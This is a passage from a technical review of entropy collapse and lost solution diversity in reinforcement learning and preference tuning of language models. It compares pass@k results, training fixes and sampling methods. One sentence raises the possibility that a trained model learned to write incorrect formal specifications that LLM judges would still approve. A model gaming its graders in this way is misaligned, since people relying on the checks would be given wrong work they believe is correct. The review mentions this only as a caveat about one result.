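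Hao and colleagues also compared estimates of entropy change at individual tokens with the actual changes in three Qwen models. Hao and colleagues' own estimate had a correlation of about 0.4 with the actual changes, while Cui and colleagues' estimate reached at most 0.05. Cui and colleagues had tested their formula on whole answers and averaged over many prompts, where it tracked the overall trend well. The formula explains why entropy falls, but it doesn't reliably identify which tokens are responsible.

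In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the role of right answers by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different subsets of tokens. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they used only tokens with non-negative advantages, but ended at 0.88 when they used only tokens with non-positive advantages. The model samples likely tokens most often, so these tokens dominate both right and wrong answers, and as a result rewards mostly concentrate probability while penalties mostly spread it out.

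### Ways to keep entropy up

The most direct method is an **entropy bonus**, which adds α × H to the training objective, but it is hard to choose a good value for α. Jin and colleagues found that 0.001 reduced the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy climb continuously later in training. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) call this an entropy explosion and say it makes training unstable (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*). As with the pure entropy term in preference tuning, a large bonus can reward gibberish. An adaptive bonus reduces this risk by switching on only when entropy falls below a target.

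*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to each token's advantage. It found that words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, so the added term should encourage the model to explore at those points. But Hao and colleagues found that this method can speed up the collapse in entropy. The probabilities of high-entropy tokens change the most in each update, and increasing those tokens' advantages amplifies the change even when entropy is falling.

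**Looser upper clipping.** GRPO limits how much a batch of answers can change a token's probability. By default, it stops reinforcing a rewarded token once the token's probability reaches 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the answer. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective limit, because 1.2 × 90% is more than 100%.

Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, a change they call Clip-Higher. A token that started at a probability of 1% and hit the limit in ten consecutive batches would reach 11.8% instead of 6.2%. They left the lower limit alone because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. Clip-Higher stopped the collapse and raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. All their changes together raised the score from 30% to 50%, but they added them one at a time,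 so the gain from each may depend on the order.

Cui and colleagues introduced two methods that target the tokens with high covariance in their formula. Clip-Cov excludes a small random selection of these tokens from each update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to those with the highest covariance. *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training software verl, reports their results on seven maths benchmarks. The average rose from 38.6% under GRPO to 40.6% with KL-Cov for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 21.8% to 36.8%, but its score on MATH-500, an easier set, rose by only 0.4 points.

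**Reweighting positive advantages.** Since rewards for right answers cause most of the collapse in entropy, Jin and colleagues gave tokens with positive advantages a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls when entropy is below a target and rises when entropy is above it. Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, reduces the weight of any token whose update would change entropy too much. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on maths and programming with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

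### Does higher entropy lead to better models?

Jin and colleagues compared many of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, drawing 64 answers to each problem. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Training method | Final entropy | Right on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
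| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Adaptive bonus, high target | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

The trained models' single-attempt scores differ by only about two points and bear little relation to entropy. The method with the lowest entropy has the second-best score in the table. KL-Cov, which produced the large gain on the 32-billion-parameter model, scored slightly below both versions of GRPO here.

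Coverage, in the last column, fits the capability argument better. The two models that ended with almost no entropy solved about 71% of the problems at least once, and the others solved 73% to 76%. Increasing the number of updates per batch from one to four raised the single-attempt score by 0.9 points but reduced coverage by 3.1. These differences are small, since one AIME problem shifts the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. (Whether a base model can overtake its trained version with enough attempts is a separate dispute.)

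The variety of the training problems had a similar effect. Jin and colleagues trained one model on about 17,000 problems and another on 616 from a few clusters of similar problems. The second model did slightly better on single attempts (45.1% vs. 44.1%) but had lower coverage (69.6% vs. 74.4%).

They also tested whether performance can rise only if entropy falls. With the adaptive bonus set to the model's entropy before training, entropy dipped and then recovered to about that level. The score on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the model trained without the bonus. A model can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy, so Cui and colleagues' formula is not a general law. The result doesn't contradict their fits, which cover only training without entropy control, and it is consistent with their view that controlling entropy can raise the limit on performance.

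Entropy was also a poor guide to performance on most benchmarks. Jin and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between entropy and single-attempt scores, with lower entropy accompanying better scores, only on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark (−0.89). On the five maths benchmarks, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. The correlations between entropy and coverage were positive on all five maths benchmarks, from 0.13 to 0.59, so higher entropy went with somewhat better results over many attempts.

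Lower entropy can even be a useful training signal. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy without checking whether its answers are correct. Like majority voting, this can work if the model's most likely answer is usually correct. But it would also make the model more confident when that answer is wrong, and it doesn't reward finding a new method.

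Jin and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary GRPO training. The model became more confident in both its right and wrong answers, and the gap in confidence between them narrowed, which makes confidence less useful for choosing among answers. This overconfidence was worse when entropy fell further.

### Why token entropy can miss a loss of strategies

Token entropy measures variation in every choice of word, and most of these choices have nothing to do with how the model solves a problem. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.1 nats each, for a total of 20. An even choice between two strategies contributes at most log 2, or 0.69, to that total. If the model drops one strategy, the average falls by only 0.0035 per token, and slightly more varied wording can offset the loss. Training with an entropy bonus can therefore reach its target entropy if the model learns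 to write "so" and "thus" equally often, even if it uses only one strategy.

A model can also explore different strategies while its average entropy is close to zero. If it picks between two strategies with equal probability in its first word and writes everything after that with certainty, its average entropy over 200 tokens is only 0.0035, which counts as entropy collapse by the usual measure.

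Jin and colleagues report that the diversity of answers closely followed entropy during training, with an average correlation of 0.88 for their main measure. However, that measure counts repeated runs of words, so it captures diversity of wording, which was a poor guide to diversity of meaning in the Olmo models.

Semantic entropy is a more relevant measure because it ignores wording. Cao and colleagues sample several answers to a problem, group them by final result and calculate the entropy over the groups. If every answer reaches 25, semantic entropy is zero, however different the explanations are. Cao and colleagues order training problems by semantic entropy, starting with those on which the model's answers agree. They combine this with a KL penalty on low-entropy tokens, and report that the full method beat other entropy-based methods on six benchmarks with models of 1.5 to 14 billion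 parameters.

Semantic entropy has limits too. If a model always makes the same mistake on a problem, its semantic entropy is zero, so the problem is grouped with the easy ones. Two different methods that reach the same answer also count as one.

Strategy-guided exploration varies the method directly. The model first writes several short plans, and each answer in the group follows one of them. In the geometry example, if eight of the 16 answers had to use classical constructions, the chance of at least one success would rise from 28% to 98%. The model must be able to propose a useful plan and carry it out, however, and *Beyond Accuracy* found mixed results from simply asking models for several strategies. Training also has to reward the choice of plan. Otherwise, the model may learn to use constructions when a plan calls for them without learning to try them unprompted.

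### Training on a model's own outputs

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has a model answer many problems, then fine-tunes it on only the correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* places this technique in the same family as GRPO. When developers repeat it, any variety lost in one round carries over to the next, because the narrower model generates the new training data. Suppose a model uses one method in 90% of its solutions and another in 10%, with success rates of 60% and 40%. If each new model copies the mix of methods in the correct solutions, the second method's share falls to 6.9% after one round, 1.4% after five and 0.2% after ten, even if it is the only one that works on some harder problems. Chance can speed up the loss. If the first round produced four correct solutions per problem, about three-quarters of the problems would have no example of the second method. Keeping solutions that use different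 methods would slow the loss, but a filter can't restore a method that the model no longer uses. Restoring it would require solutions from earlier versions, other models or people.

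## Whether reinforcement learning narrows the set of solvable problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt. Researchers disagree about how it affects the set of problems the model can solve at all. The usual test compares pass@k before and after training, with k in the hundreds so that rare solutions have a chance to appear.

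### The evidence for narrowing

The dispute took shape with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They took Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with a version that other researchers had trained directly from it using GRPO. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem on six maths benchmarks.

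The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew, usually in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in tests on programming and on maths problems with pictures, though these starting models had already been through some post-training.

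Lucky guesses could explain a result like this. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On grade-school maths, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the base model's successes look about as genuine as the trained model's. Programming problems guard better against luck, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

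The problems solved before and after training also overlapped heavily. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR sharpens the base model's existing abilities, and that these abilities limit what the trained model can do. As further evidence, they report that the base model assigns a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

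Others had seen pass@k fall too. According to Yue and colleagues, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that it dropped quickly and didn't recover when they trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths. Supervised fine-tuning may also cause such a fall, since *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* reports that longer fine-tuning made success less evenly spread over problems.

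### How large the loss is

For a more controlled test, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the trained model scored less than one point below the base model at k = 256. Models trained with five other algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of them were slightly above the base model. On MATH-500, an easier set, the models trained with all six algorithms beat the base model at k = 256. The paper's claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore too strong for its shorter runs.

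The loss after 450 steps is larger, about 43 of the 821 problems. But with 128 problems per step, that run went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only three points on the test problems. Some of the narrowing may come from repeating a small training set rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

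Yue and colleagues also tested whether low entropy explains the gap. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy doesn't fully explain the gap. A weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) made pass@128 much worse. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little.

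### Results that point the other way

Counting only final answers may overstate the base model's ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which RLVR looks better when the measure also takes the reasoning into account. It also cites *ProRL* (2025), which reports that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the set of solvable problems. If so, long training doesn't always produce the decline seen between steps 150 and 450.

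Cai and colleagues designed a method for the problems that GRPO learns nothing from, because every sampled answer is wrong. It has three steps, which they repeat three times:

1. Draw 256 answers to each training problem to find out which ones the model solves rarely or never.
2. Pick 20 to 43 problems near that limit, have a stronger model write out solutions, and fine-tune on them.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but still produces some successes.

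The second step only has to make a correct answer possible, so that GRPO has something to reinforce. Cai and colleagues cite a controlled study in which Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also stress training on problems at the edge of a model's competence.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three maths benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Some of the starting scores are implausibly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. The test may have cut off its answers or parsed them incorrectly. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to finish answers in the expected format. The main comparison also doesn't include a model given the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't separate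 the effects of the two.

Yue and colleagues agree that a model can learn to solve new problems from a stronger teacher. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tried.

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of reinforcement learning itself adding to what a model can solve. Their task is to translate a programming problem from English into a formal specification in Lean, which states exactly which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,500 examples, then ran reinforcement learning on problems not in those examples.

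On 300 test problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7%. The trained model reached 88.2% with eight attempts, while the fine-tuned model it started from reached 85.7% with 256. Pass@k can't fall as k grows, so the trained model is ahead at every k from 8 to 256, and its lead is larger at smaller k. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model didn't, and missed one that its starting model solved.

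A specification counted as correct if it passed the tests and language model judges approved it, so the trained model might have learned to write incorrect specifications that the judges would approve. Experts who reviewed 100 accepted specifications confirmed 90. That error rate is too high to ignore, but it seems unlikely to explain a lead of 32 problems out of 300 unless most of the errors fell on those problems.

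### Why the results differ

| | Yue and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mostly maths | Maths | Formal specifications |
| Model before RL | Base model, for maths | Base, instruction-tuned or reasoning model | Fine-tuned on the task |
| Teacher's solutions | None | 20–43 per round | Only before RL |
| Reward | Right or wrong | Right or wrong | Partial credit |
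| Effect of RL at k = 256 | Small gain to moderate loss | Large gain with the teacher, about none without | Large gain |

The effect of reinforcement learning may depend most on the task, because a model has more left to learn from practice when it has only just learned a task. Pretraining data contain a lot of school and competition maths, so a base model probably has many ways of solving such problems before any reinforcement learning. Formal specifications in this format were new to Qwen3.8-27B. Before fine-tuning, it produced an acceptable one in four attempts for only 14.3% of problems.

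The reward may also have helped. In 37% of the groups of answers for writing specifications, no answer was fully successful. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for steps such as producing code that compiles, so rewards still differed within 87.9% of those groups and the model could learn from them. They also trained the model to repair its failed answers using error messages, so it could learn from more than its rare successes.

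Wang and colleagues compare the trained model with its fine-tuned starting point and don't report how the original Qwen3.8-27B would do with 256 attempts, which limits what the specification result can prove. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning can only sharpen the model it starts from, because here it started from the fine-tuned model.

### A theory of the price

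Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, a single-author preprint, offers a mathematical account of when narrowing has to happen. It treats a model as choosing among strategies that it shares across problems. Let w_j be the share of attempts that use strategy j, and q_xj the chance that strategy j solves problem x. The chance of solving problem x on one attempt is then

p_x = Σ w_j q_xj, summed over the strategies j,

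and pass@1 is the average of p_x over all problems. Training changes the shares w_j but leaves every q_xj as it was. In the idealised version, it multiplies each share by a factor that grows exponentially with the strategy's average success, much as preference tuning does with an answer's reward.

Suppose a model can try two geometry problems, A and B, using either coordinates or classical constructions. With coordinates, it solves A 80% of the time and never solves B. With classical constructions, it solves B 40% of the time and never solves A.

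| Attempts that use coordinates | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 30% | 25% | 28% | 96% |
| 50% (before training) | 40% | 20% | 30% | 94% |
| 90% | 72% | 4% | 38% | 67% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Coordinates succeed more often on average, so training shifts attempts towards them. Moving one percentage point of attempts from constructions to coordinates raises success on A by 0.8 points and lowers success on B by 0.4 points, so any rise in pass@1 makes B harder to solve. At k = 2, a model that has moved to 90% coordinates and the original model both solve half the problems on average. From k = 3 onwards, the original solves more.

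Liu proves that this holds for any number of strategies if each one is the only way to solve some problems. Any change that raises pass@1 then lowers the success rate on at least one problem. A softer version allows other strategies to solve those problems occasionally. The exact condition is that there is a positive weight for every problem such that all strategies have the same weighted success. In the example, weights of 1 for A and 2 for B work, since 1 × 0.8 = 2 × 0.4.

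Shifting toward one strategy doesn't lower success on any problem if that strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem. If coordinates also solved B 60% of the time, they would beat constructions on both problems. Using coordinates in 90% of attempts instead of 50% would then raise success on A from 40% to 72% and on B from 50% to 58%.

It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best one for some problem. Liu gives an example with three strategies and three problems:

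| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Strategy 2 | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Strategy 3 | 96% | 96% | 100% |

Each strategy is the best at one problem. But a model that splits its attempts 60/40 between strategies 1 and 2 solves the three problems 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. If it switches entirely to strategy 3, it solves them 96%, 96% and 100% of the time, so its success rate doesn't fall on any problem.

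A lower success rate on some problem doesn't by itself make the pass@k curves cross. If success on an easy problem falls from 90% to 70%, ten attempts will still almost always solve it. For large k, which model scores higher depends on the hardest problems. Liu therefore also assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. Training then makes the model use all of those strategies less often, so the base model must eventually overtake the trained one as k grows. Problem B in the first example meets this condition.

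The theorem's relevance depends on whether training leaves each strategy's success rates unchanged. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of solvable problems and can only move along a trade-off. This follows almost directly from the model's assumption that training can't improve a strategy or add a new one. But a student who practises using coordinates gets better at using them as well as using them more often, and the same could be true of a language model. That would easily explain the large gains on formal specifications.

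Liu didn't train any models to test the theory, and checked its predictions only against pass@k curves from one other paper. The theory does explain how a model can get better on average while losing solutions, and why the loss should be worse when problems need specialised methods.

### Where the lost solutions go

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured how often a model tries an approach and how well it carries that approach out. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle, so the researchers could see which ones a model had stopped finding.

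They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and drew 320 answers per puzzle at several points during training:

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training first expanded the set of puzzles the model could solve, then narrowed it. The early expansion came at least partly from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid form. At the end of training, the model still solved more puzzles in 256 attempts than the base model had. Reinforcement learning therefore appears to widen the model's range if the final model is compared with the base model, but to collapse it if the comparison starts at step 50.

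The narrowing happened mostly at the start of a solution. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and looked at openings that the model rarely used. At step 275, the model completed a solution with the required opening 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when the researchers wrote the opening for it. With the same help, the step-50 model did so only 11.3% of the time, so training had made the model better at completing these solutions even as it became less likely to start them.

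This contradicts Liu's assumption that success rates within a strategy stay fixed, but it supports the idea that training moves attempts away from useful strategies. It also explains why a higher temperature does so little. If a model hardly ever starts with "4 ×", adding randomness to every later word mostly disrupts the solutions it does start. Zhou and Li found that asking for other methods didn't bring the lost solutions back either. But blending some layers of the final model with those from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% with no loss in pass@1.

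Countdown solutions are short, and most of their difficulty lies in choosing where to start. On longer maths problems, with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, Zhou and Li again found that variety fell at the first calculation, but the models also had difficulty carrying out the rest of the solution. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning kept more than twice as much variety in its solutions as the models trained with reinforcement learning, so how far pass@k falls depends on the kind of training.

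*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* predicts that the losses fall on borderline problems, which the base model solves on roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Repeated sampling can solve these problems, but a training group of eight attempts will usually contain no correct answer. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model, which can stop producing the rare correct solution before training reinforces it.

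### Anchoring to the base model

The same paper proposes a fix called per-problem base anchoring. For each training problem, the method draws eight answers from a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, the method ignores the reward and applies only a KL penalty towards the base model.

Averaged over three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO scored 25.1% at pass@1 and 68.3% at pass@256. With anchoring, the scores were 29.0% and 73.0%, compared with 10.2% and 69.1% for the base model. In single runs, a KL penalty on every problem and an entropy bonus each gave a higher pass@256 than GRPO but a lower pass@1. Anchoring can keep training from erasing the base model's solutions, but it can't add new ones.

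These results need independent confirmation because some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 borderline problems that the base model could solve, but only 201 problems in total. On two benchmarks, the scores of its first GRPO run at k = 1 and k = 256 also match those published by Yue and colleagues to the decimal, even though the two training runs differed in length and batch size.

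### Training on many attempts directly

If users will take the best of k attempts, another fix is to train the model to maximise pass@k instead of pass@1. For tasks with graded scores, the equivalent is max@k, the expected score of the best of k answers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) is one of several papers that use this approach.

Training for pass@k gives more weight to hard problems. Raising a problem's success rate from 1% to 2% adds 7.2 points to its pass@8, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06 points, although both changes count the same towards pass@1. In the example with coordinates and constructions, training for pass@10 would lead the model to use coordinates in 38% of its attempts (the first row of the table). It would solve 96% of problems in ten attempts, but its pass@1 would be 28%, lower than before training.

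On any single problem, a higher success rate improves both measures, so pass@k doesn't reward variety itself. It favours variety only when raising the success rate on one problem lowers it on another, as with A and B. Training on pass@k also needs successful attempts to learn from, so it does little for problems the model almost never solves. *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (2025) argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a lack of exploration but isn't a suitable training objective.

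### Who needs many attempts

The dispute hardly matters to someone who wants one right answer. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3%, and a user who reads a single reply gets the whole benefit. Someone who takes a majority vote doesn't gain from the base model's rare solutions either, since more common answers would win the vote.

The loss affects people who can check answers automatically and make many attempts per problem. With 256 attempts per problem, they would have solved about five percentage points more of the problems with the base model than with the 450-step version. Formal proof and program search both work this way, so the capability argument holds there for models that have narrowed in this way. However, these users can divide their attempts between the trained model and an earlier version if the developer makes one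 available.

Large values of k may also become less common as single attempts get longer and more expensive. In Epoch AI's tests on unsolved Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra made a handful of attempts at each. At such a small k, a higher success rate per attempt usually matters more than rare alternatives. But an agent that works for hours tries many ideas within one attempt. If narrowing makes it keep starting in the same way, its pass@1 could fall too. None of the studies here tested this, and their models had at most 32 billion parameters.

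## Methods that restore variety and what they cost in quality

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but beyond some point it also makes them worse. Another method improves on temperature only if it gives more variety at the same quality or higher quality at the same variety.

### The diversity–quality curve

A base model gives varied but often poor answers, while its post-trained version gives better answers that are more alike. Most methods for restoring variety have a setting that moves a model between these extremes. Researchers measure diversity and quality at several values of the setting and plot the results as a curve.

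One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both diversity and quality and better on one of them. One method dominates another if, for every setting of the other method, it has a setting that dominates it. Suppose three temperatures give scores for diversity and quality of (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and a new method has one setting, which scores (2.5, 2.5). The new method's setting dominates the middle temperature, but someone who needs a quality of 3 should still use the lowest temperature.

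Some papers reduce the curve to a single number, the hypervolume. This is the area, measured from a chosen reference point, of all combinations of diversity and quality that at least one setting matches or beats. With the reference point at zero, the three temperatures cover an area of 6 and the new method covers 6.25. A method can therefore have the larger hypervolume without dominating.

Quality on these curves is usually an average over answers. An average suits a user who reads one reply, but a user who can check a hundred attempts may solve more problems with a setting that scores worse on average. A better curve is therefore only indirect evidence that a method makes a model more capable.

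### Changing how the model samples

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so it can introduce an error at many points in a long answer. Suppose that at every step one sensible token has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally.

| Temperature | Chance of nonsense at each token | Chance of nonsense somewhere in 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 10% |
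| 1.2 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1.4 | 4.9% | 99% |

Each nonsensical token is still very unlikely at a temperature of 1.4, but there are so many of them that the model has a real chance of picking one. That token can then derail the rest of the answer, because the model continues from whatever it has already written.

Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction, such as a tenth, of the most likely token's. In the example, it would remove all 1,000 nonsensical tokens. Slocum and colleagues found that it made much higher temperatures usable in a preference-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. They tested plain sampling up to a temperature of 1.5 and min-p up to 4, because answers beyond those limits were nearly always nonsense.

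A cut-off like this can remove rare but useful tokens along with bad ones. If a model starts 95% of its geometry solutions with coordinates and 5% with a classical construction, a threshold of one tenth excludes constructions, unless the software first narrows the gap enough by raising the temperature.

Another option is to vary the temperature within an answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes a schedule that starts with a high temperature and lowers it as the answer gets longer. In an experiment on exam questions, majority votes were more accurate when the sampled answers diverged early rather than late. This fits the evidence that the opening of a solution often determines its method.

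**Verbalized Sampling** changes the prompt instead. It asks the model to write several answers with a probability for each, then draws one of them. Asking for a list also made GPT-4o's product ideas more varied than asking for one idea at a time.

The stated probabilities may be unreliable, however. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested Verbalized Sampling on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They described a distribution in the prompt, such as the highest roll of several dice, and measured how far the model's samples were from it. On their scale, perfect sampling would score zero. Verbalized Sampling reduced the typical error only from 0.59 to 0.52, and the probabilities the model wrote down were about as wrong as its samples. They tested how well a very small model could reproduce a given distribution, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works for brainstorming.

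Making a model reason in another language can increase variety at almost no measured cost. The averages from Xu and Zhang hide large differences between languages:

| Model | Language of reasoning | Distinct answers | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | English | 28.6% | 96.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Swedish | 36.7% | 96.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hebrew | 41.3% | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | English | 38.3% | 95.8 |
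| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Hebrew | 49.6% | 89.2 |

For Qwen3-8B, Swedish gives more distinct answers than English with the same quality. Hebrew gives even more variety, but it lowers the DeepSeek model's quality score by almost seven points. Languages whose internal representations are farther from English tended to increase variety more. The quality scores come from a language model judge that rated nearly everything above 90, so the scores may not reflect smaller losses. The questions were also open-ended, and a loss of accuracy in an unfamiliar language would matter more in mathematics.

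### Combining a model with its base version

A developer with both a base model and its post-trained version can try to get variety from the first and quality from the second. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) does this token by token. In one version of the method, the base model chooses the next token whenever the probability of its most likely token is below a threshold γ, and the post-trained model chooses otherwise. If γ is 0.5, for example, the base model chooses when its most likely token has a probability of 30%, but not when it has 90%. Raising γ lets the base model choose more of the tokens, which makes the output more varied.

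Other versions leave punctuation, formatting and function words such as "and" to the post-trained model, which keeps the style coherent. The chapter on this method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that it reached more of the region where diversity and quality are both high than other methods did. However, both models have to run to produce a single answer.

Sumita and colleagues avoid this drawback by merging the two models into one, without further training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the merged model takes its first layers from the post-trained model and the rest from the base model. A model with 32 layers can be split in 31 places. Moving the split later generally brought the merged model's diversity of meaning closer to that of the post-trained model.

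They compared all the splits with a range of temperatures, using versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the hypervolumes, multiplied by 1,000, with diversity measured by embedding distance.

| Model and task | Merged models | Base model, varying temperature | Post-trained model, varying temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, translation | 17.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
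| Llama 2, summarisation | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5, translation | 11.5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, summarisation | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0 |

Merging clearly beat adjusting temperature for Llama 2, but for Qwen2.5 it did no better than the base model at various temperatures. The zeros in the last column are weak evidence about post-training, because every model was tested on plain text without the chat template that a post-trained model expects. The missing template probably explains why the post-trained Qwen2.5 did worse than its base model on both tasks.

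Users seldom want much variety in translation or summarisation. Sumita and colleagues also measured diversity in stories and dialogue, but they did not measure quality there, so some of the added variety could be incoherence. They warn that a merged model may lose some of the safety behaviour its post-trained parent learned.

The experiment on Countdown puzzles is more relevant to the capability argument. There, blending layers from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning recovered lost solutions without lowering single-attempt accuracy.

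### Changing the objective of preference tuning

Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning uses separate weights in the training objective for entropy (α) and for staying close to the reference model (β). In standard preference tuning, the two weights are equal.

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole answers. At a ratio of 2, an answer that was 100 times as likely as another becomes 10 times as likely, so it is still the more likely of the two. Raising the token temperature can reverse the order, because an answer with many tokens that had plausible alternatives loses more probability than an answer with few.

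In theory, a temperature on whole answers could also favour nonsense, since nonsensical texts vastly outnumber sensible ones. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high ratios, but the answers never became mostly nonsense, even at a ratio of 11. This may be because the model learned from pairs of ordinary answers, so its training did not encourage gibberish.

A test on general chat compared Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with DPO to the same model trained with Soft Preference Learning, using 16 sampled answers to each of 500 prompts. Pairing three measures of diversity with three of quality gave nine trade-off curves. Soft Preference Learning dominated DPO with ordinary temperature sampling on all nine. When the comparison also included min-p and two similar cut-offs, it came out ahead on six.

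To test problem solving, they then trained another 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and sampled 128 solutions to each of 400 problems, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from the harder MATH set. They counted a problem as solved if any of its solutions was correct.

- **Easy and medium problems:** standard DPO did best.
- **Hard problems, few samples:** the more varied settings started out behind DPO.
- **Hard problems, many samples:** both higher temperature and Soft Preference Learning overtook DPO, and Soft Preference Learning did best.

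On the hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning with 128 samples beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher temperature by 4%. It needed 84 samples to match what DPO achieved with 128, and 106 to match DPO with a higher temperature.

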